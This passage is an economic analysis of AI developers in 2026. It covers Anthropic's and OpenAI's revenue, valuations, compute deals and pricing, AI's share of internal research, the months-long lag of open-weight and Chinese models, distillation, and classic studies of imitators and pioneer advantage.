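In the first two rows, Anthropic would be financially comfortable, given its cash in hand. In the third, it would have to pay for several years of idle or unprofitable capacity. It could drop some of that capacity, because either side can leave the SpaceXAI contract at 90 days' notice from early 2027. That contract is worth about $37 billion a year at full delivery.

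Anthropic's share price also reflects an expectation that AI will do much more work than it does now. At $83 a share, the company is worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue. For shareholders to get a 5 percent annual return from profits, it must eventually earn $75 billion a year. At a 15 percent margin, that takes $500 billion in annual revenue, equal to a tenth of the American white-collar wage bill. Doubling the margin would halve the revenue needed, but competition makes such a margin harder to sustain.

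Some of the investors are also suppliers. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more, Google has committed up to $40 billion, and Anthropic will pay each of them more than $110 billion for computing power. Critics call these deals circular. The deals don't inflate revenue from customers, who pay with their own money. But they make the funding a weaker sign of confidence, because chip and cloud companies, unlike ordinary shareholders, also gain sales from the companies they fund.

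Who pays for AI development differs by company and by date. Anthropic's customers now pay it roughly what it spends on developing models, while investors back the much larger spending it has promised. OpenAI still relies on investors' expectations to fund its development. It recently raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. The $11 billion would cover one quarter's loss.

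### Prices

Developers charge mostly by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Buyers care about the cost of finished work, which can rise even as the price per token falls. In a made-up case, an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens on a report. Half of its reports are acceptable, so each acceptable report costs $4. A new model costs $5 per million tokens, but it uses a million tokens to plan, draft and check each report. Eighty percent of its reports are acceptable, so each acceptable report costs $6.25. The buyer may still prefer the new model, because people would spend less time checking and discarding bad reports.

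On the Remote Labor Index, which tests hard assignments, testers let Claude Fable 5 spend five times as much per project as the first agents, but it also completed many more projects. For work that models could already do, the cost of a task has been falling. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, completes tasks for about 40 percent less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 handles typical workloads for about 25 percent less than Fable 5. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's explanation, "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". These are Anthropic's own figures, but buyers can check them against their bills. In October OpenAI began selling GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models.

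Lower prices make AI cheaper than a person for more tasks, so the automated share can rise without any gain in capability. But they can also reduce the seller's profit. Suppose a developer charges $1 for a task that costs it 15 cents to run. If it cuts both the price and the cost by 40 percent, it keeps the same percentage margin but earns 51 cents a task instead of 85, so it has to sell two thirds more tasks to earn as much as before. Its profit will rise if cheaper AI opens up a lot of new work, but fall if its customers already automate everything they want to.

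So far, Anthropic has gained far more revenue from growth in use than it has lost to price cuts. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in use must have added about $6 billion, a tenth of which went back to customers through lower prices. That share could grow a great deal if OpenAI and others keep cutting prices, which would leave Anthropic with less to spend on its next model unless further growth in use made up the loss.

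### Capability beside revenue

If the reinvestment loop works, more revenue should eventually speed up progress, or at least keep it from slowing. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The yearly gain stayed almost the same even though, over roughly the same period, the combined quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose more than fivefold, as did Anthropic's spending on training and research computing.

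In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam finds no sign that capability has sped up along with revenue, and he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. The timing of the one clear acceleration in Epoch AI's index supports him. The best score began to rise about 90 percent faster around April 2024, in a year when Anthropic earned less than $400 million, so customers' money can hardly have paid for the acceleration.

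At Cunningham and colleagues' 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency, a steady gain of 15 points a year corresponds to about a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power, so it doesn't mean that progress has stalled. Exponential growth in spending is producing exponential growth in the computing power available to the systems. Naam's evidence counts only against faster-than-exponential growth.

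The simple model compares how many times over each step multiplies cost and revenue. If one step is a year's progress, about 15 index points, Anthropic's development computing costs rose about fivefold and its revenue 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. This is the favourable case, in which the wait for each step is shorter than the last. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose five- to sixfold. If OpenAI's development costs grew as fast as Anthropic's, the pair's cost and revenue multiples were nearly equal, which in the model gives plain exponential growth. Some of Anthropic's advantage came from winning customers OpenAI might otherwise have had, and an industry as a whole can't grow that way. The third quarter was also unfavourable, with computing costs up by about 75% and revenue by less than 50%.

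Progress looks more favourable on METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length has doubled about every four months on several recent readings, up from about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. But METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit in the spring, so the measure could not have shown any acceleration in the second half of 2026.

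The best reply to Naam is that AI revenue has not yet had time to affect capability. Anthropic books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it committed to the chips behind its mid-2026 models in 2025 or earlier, when investors were paying. The revenue of 2026 will buy computing power that arrives in 2027 and 2028. If this is right, we would expect a steady index in 2026 even if the revenue loop is strong, and Naam's evidence counts more heavily against the technological loop, which is quicker and needs no new data centres.

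### How much research AI now leads

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and as a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do so. On that reading, its investors are paying for Good's idea as well as for sales to offices.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be biased, but that bias would have had to change greatly within six months to produce a rise of that size. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September. That figure is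 weaker evidence of faster research, given how little finished software the extra code on GitHub produced.

OpenAI has reported the dollar value of its researchers' use of coding agents. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily use rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, more than the $120,000 average pay in American computer and mathematical occupations. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. A company short of chips would hardly allow so much use unless its managers thought it worthwhile, since the same chips could serve customers. But the rise in spending, like the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's computing power for internal coding, may reflect faster-growing inputs more than faster research.

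People also still direct much of the work. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human help.

In a risk factor in its November filing, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic states that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weaker than a forecast, though Anthropic did add the sentence after the previous version. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI release in 2027 should provide a test, because they will be the first to draw on a full year of research in which AI had a large part. If that part matters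 as much as the companies suggest, the index should climb noticeably faster than 15 points a year.

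## Records of past leads: how fast followers catch up

Even if AI speeds up research in 2027, the first mover benefits only until its rivals catch up, which in AI has usually taken months. Epoch AI recorded which model had the best score on its Capabilities Index, and for how long. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

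These figures are for individual models, so a lead ends even when a company overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and o1 for the next 98, so the company stayed ahead for 194 days, until March 2025. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. If revenue grows four- to fivefold a year, a seven-week lead makes the leader's revenue only 20 to 25 percent larger than the follower's, while a 194-day lead makes it slightly more than twice as large.

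### Open-weight and Chinese models

Many followers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. The best of these open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates for open-weight models and for Chinese developers largely describe the same companies.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

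In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills. It had models attempt 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared the general capabilities of Chinese and American models. The GLM models in the table come from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

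| Follower | What the test covers | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General capability | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General capability | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | General capability | CAISI | About 6 |
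| Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | General capability | Epoch AI | 7, with a range of 4 to 14 |

The estimates are closer than they look. In Epoch AI's data, open-weight models trailed the best models by 8 points on average, and the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year, so the gap equals six or seven months of progress. The four-month figure is low because it comes from a lenient test.

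It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's latest measurement of the lag is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025. But it warns that followers may take longer to match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that limits on chips and defences against copying may widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

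China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. A gap this small can be consistent with a lag of several months. If the leader scores 93 percent on a test and the follower 90, the difference is about 3 percent, even if the leader reached 90 eight months ago.

### What public scores hide

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead. The two-month figure is one analyst's estimate, but it fits Willison's guess that OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra in late July, more than a month before customers did.

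Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared tests with public and private questions and found that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because private testers often run open-weight models on other companies' servers, where the models may perform worse.

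All these lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two figures differ when the leader speeds up. If the leader gained 10 points in the last six months and the follower gains 10 points a year, the follower is six months behind by the first measure but a year behind by the second. The first mover's profits depend on the second, which nobody can measure in advance.

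### Why copying can be cheaper than inventing

A follower needs less research because it already knows what works. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and several competitors had their own within months. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with roughly a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. The same article describes how a small academic team used a general description of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to imitate it within seven months. Its version scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

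People also take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. But staff move towards the leaders too, and there is little sign that many are leaving the United States for China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. She says Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Epoch AI, comparing only junior researchers and adjusting for living costs, finds that DeepSeek pays about half as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

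A follower can also train on the output of a rival's model, a practice loosely called distillation. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens from its own R1 model to train smaller ones. The best of these scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97, but only 62 percent on a harder science test, where R1 scored 72. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers on a much larger scale. Epoch AI puts the total at perhaps 100 billion tokens, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price. By comparison, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal computing in the first half of 2026.

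Copying takes more than that comparison suggests. The follower still needs a good model to start from, and it has to train that model by trial and error on practice tasks and run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they have still had to do most of the research despite copying.

### Falling computing needs

Imitation also takes less computing power over time, as algorithms become more efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a much faster gain of tenfold a year.

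| Rate of decline | Computing needed after seven months | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 71% | 3 years 11 months |
| Halves every 8 months | 55% | 2 years 3 months |
| Halves every 5 months | 38% | 1 year 5 months |
| Falls tenfold a year | 26% | 1 year |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. Ho and colleagues measured how well models released up to 2023 predict text. A study that uses recent tests of mathematics or programming also captures the gains from reasoning and from training on other models' output. Those gains can be very large on a narrow test. In the R1 experiment, distillation gave a saving of several hundred times or more on some mathematics but only a few times on the science test.

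Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more computing power in large models than in small ones. A follower with few chips therefore benefits less from them than the leader does, and an estimate of the savings at one model size may not hold at another.

According to ChinaTalk, American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If a follower's computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, it needs about 15 months to make up a 16-fold shortage. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reached a similar figure, 13 months, from the historical relation between computing power and capability. The observed lag is about half that. The institute attributes the difference, about six and a half months, to distillation, and ChinaTalk thinks copying in all its forms saves followers slightly more time. The evidence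 for this split is thin, but it suggests that the leaders would be roughly a year ahead without copying.

### What can protect a lead

Copying a leader's models does not give followers more chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably makes up for much of a tenfold shortage of computing, but not all of it. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it cannot use the surplus for AI without more advanced chips and memory. In the United States, power and sites may be a tighter limit than chips, since developers have cancelled data centre projects because of local opposition.

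Having more capital protects the leaders less than their size suggests. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, yet its market value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 share sale to $65 billion in July. This supports Miller's argument in the 2008 debate that a promising follower can find investors. But the follower may still be unable to buy the chips it needs, and because its income is smaller, it depends more on investors' patience.

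Customer data should matter more as developers devote more of their computing to post-training, the stage that teaches a model to do particular tasks well. Qian cites an estimate that post-training will account for 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. A developer with many business customers can see which of those tasks its model fails at. But some of this data leaks out. According to ChinaTalk, resellers in China offer unauthorised access to Claude, and some sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Companies that make practice tasks for AI also sell them more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months after the first buyers get them.

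Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have reduced the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the steps the model takes. Withholding the model is more effective, since a rival can't learn from answers it never sees. But the developer then gives up the model's sales, so it has less to reinvest unless investors or older models replace that money.

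### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had an unusually good chance to keep the market for business AI. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 then led for almost a year. In 2024 OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $6 billion, while Anthropic took in $386 million. By September 2026 the two companies' annualised revenues were almost equal when counted the same way.

These revenue figures are the best independent test available, although OpenAI's are less certain than Anthropic's. Evidence on business customers alone is weaker. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures (2025) used a survey to estimate that OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some suspicion, but it shows the same trend as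 the revenue figures.

Anthropic caught up without leading in general capability. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, by one point. Anthropic had not led since the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Its revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and almost all of that growth came before Fable 5 could have contributed.

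This counts against the idea that the first company with a capable general system keeps the market, but it doesn't rule out a narrower advantage. Most of Anthropic's growth came from programming and similar work, where its models may have been the first that companies trusted, and where firms that had adapted to Claude kept buying more. OpenAI has kept its early lead among consumers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. ByteDance's figure is the largest that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives for a Chinese rival.

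Anthropic now has followers of its own. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Followers' models can also be much cheaper. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though real costs may differ. Mozilla's technology chief says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs.

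The six leading Chinese AI companies together have so far taken in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If they were simply seven months behind on the same revenue path, they would earn about two fifths as much. The shortfall probably has several causes, including a lack of chips to serve customers and the practice of giving models away. A short lag in capability can therefore go with a large and lasting gap in income, and free models can lower the leaders' prices without earning their own developers much.

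### Imitators, pioneers and profits before AI

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) used data from American firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. These figures cover everything needed to bring a product to market, including research, prototypes, factories and the start of production.

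Costs varied widely around that average. In about half of the cases, the imitator spent either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had, and in about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Patents did not stop imitation for long, since rivals copied about 60 percent of the patented products within four years. The closest AI counterparts to these imitators are developers like MiniMax and Zhipu, which know roughly what to build but still have to pay for experiments and equipment.

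Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, asked what became of the first company to sell in each of 50 product categories. Earlier studies had often relied on surveys of surviving firms, many of which described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used publications from the period, covering about 500 brands, to include pioneers that had disappeared. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed. Pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, and they still led in only 11 percent of categories. Companies that led their markets during the early years of growth did much better, but on average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer.

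Even a company that keeps its market may keep little of the value of its innovations. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, used the extent to which innovation raised profits instead of lowering prices to estimate how much innovators kept in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. They kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. Their share was about 7 percent at first, and competition then reduced it by about a fifth each year.

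In the hypothetical country where AI saves $450 billion a year, a 2.2 percent share for AI developers would be about $10 billion. That would pay for one early improvement in the simple reinvestment model, but none of the later ones. Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy, and AI developers might keep more while only a few companies can build the best systems. But Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return on capital, and by that measure the two largest AI developers have together made a loss so far.

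### Which findings carry over

Nordhaus's result is the most likely to hold for AI, because it depends on competition pushing down prices, which is already happening. The long delays in Golder and Tellis's data probably won't recur, since Anthropic caught up with OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Their finding that being first is a poor predictor of who wins has held up well in the business market. Mansfield and colleagues' ratio is harder to apply, because copying an AI model's answers costs far less than 65 percent of what it costs to invent the model, but matching the leader's computing power may cost a follower as much as it cost the leader.

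None of the three studies dealt with a product that sped up all of its maker's research. Inventing a better drug or camera did not make a company several times faster at inventing the next one, but AI might have that effect. Anthropic estimates that Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research within six months, so at a rival six months behind, people would still be leading almost all the research. If AI-led research is much faster, that rival would fall further behind even if it copied as well as before.

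Unlike Mansfield's imitators, however, the rival can often rent the leader's latest model for its own research. As in the RAND model, much depends on how much of the speed-up reaches rivals, and a developer that withholds its best system keeps more of the advantage. The measured lags do not yet show a leader pulling away. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, and most estimates for 2026 fall between six and eight. If the lag rose to the nine months that Ahmed mentions, that alone would not show that AI research had begun to favour the leader, since tighter chip controls and better defences against copying could also lengthen it.
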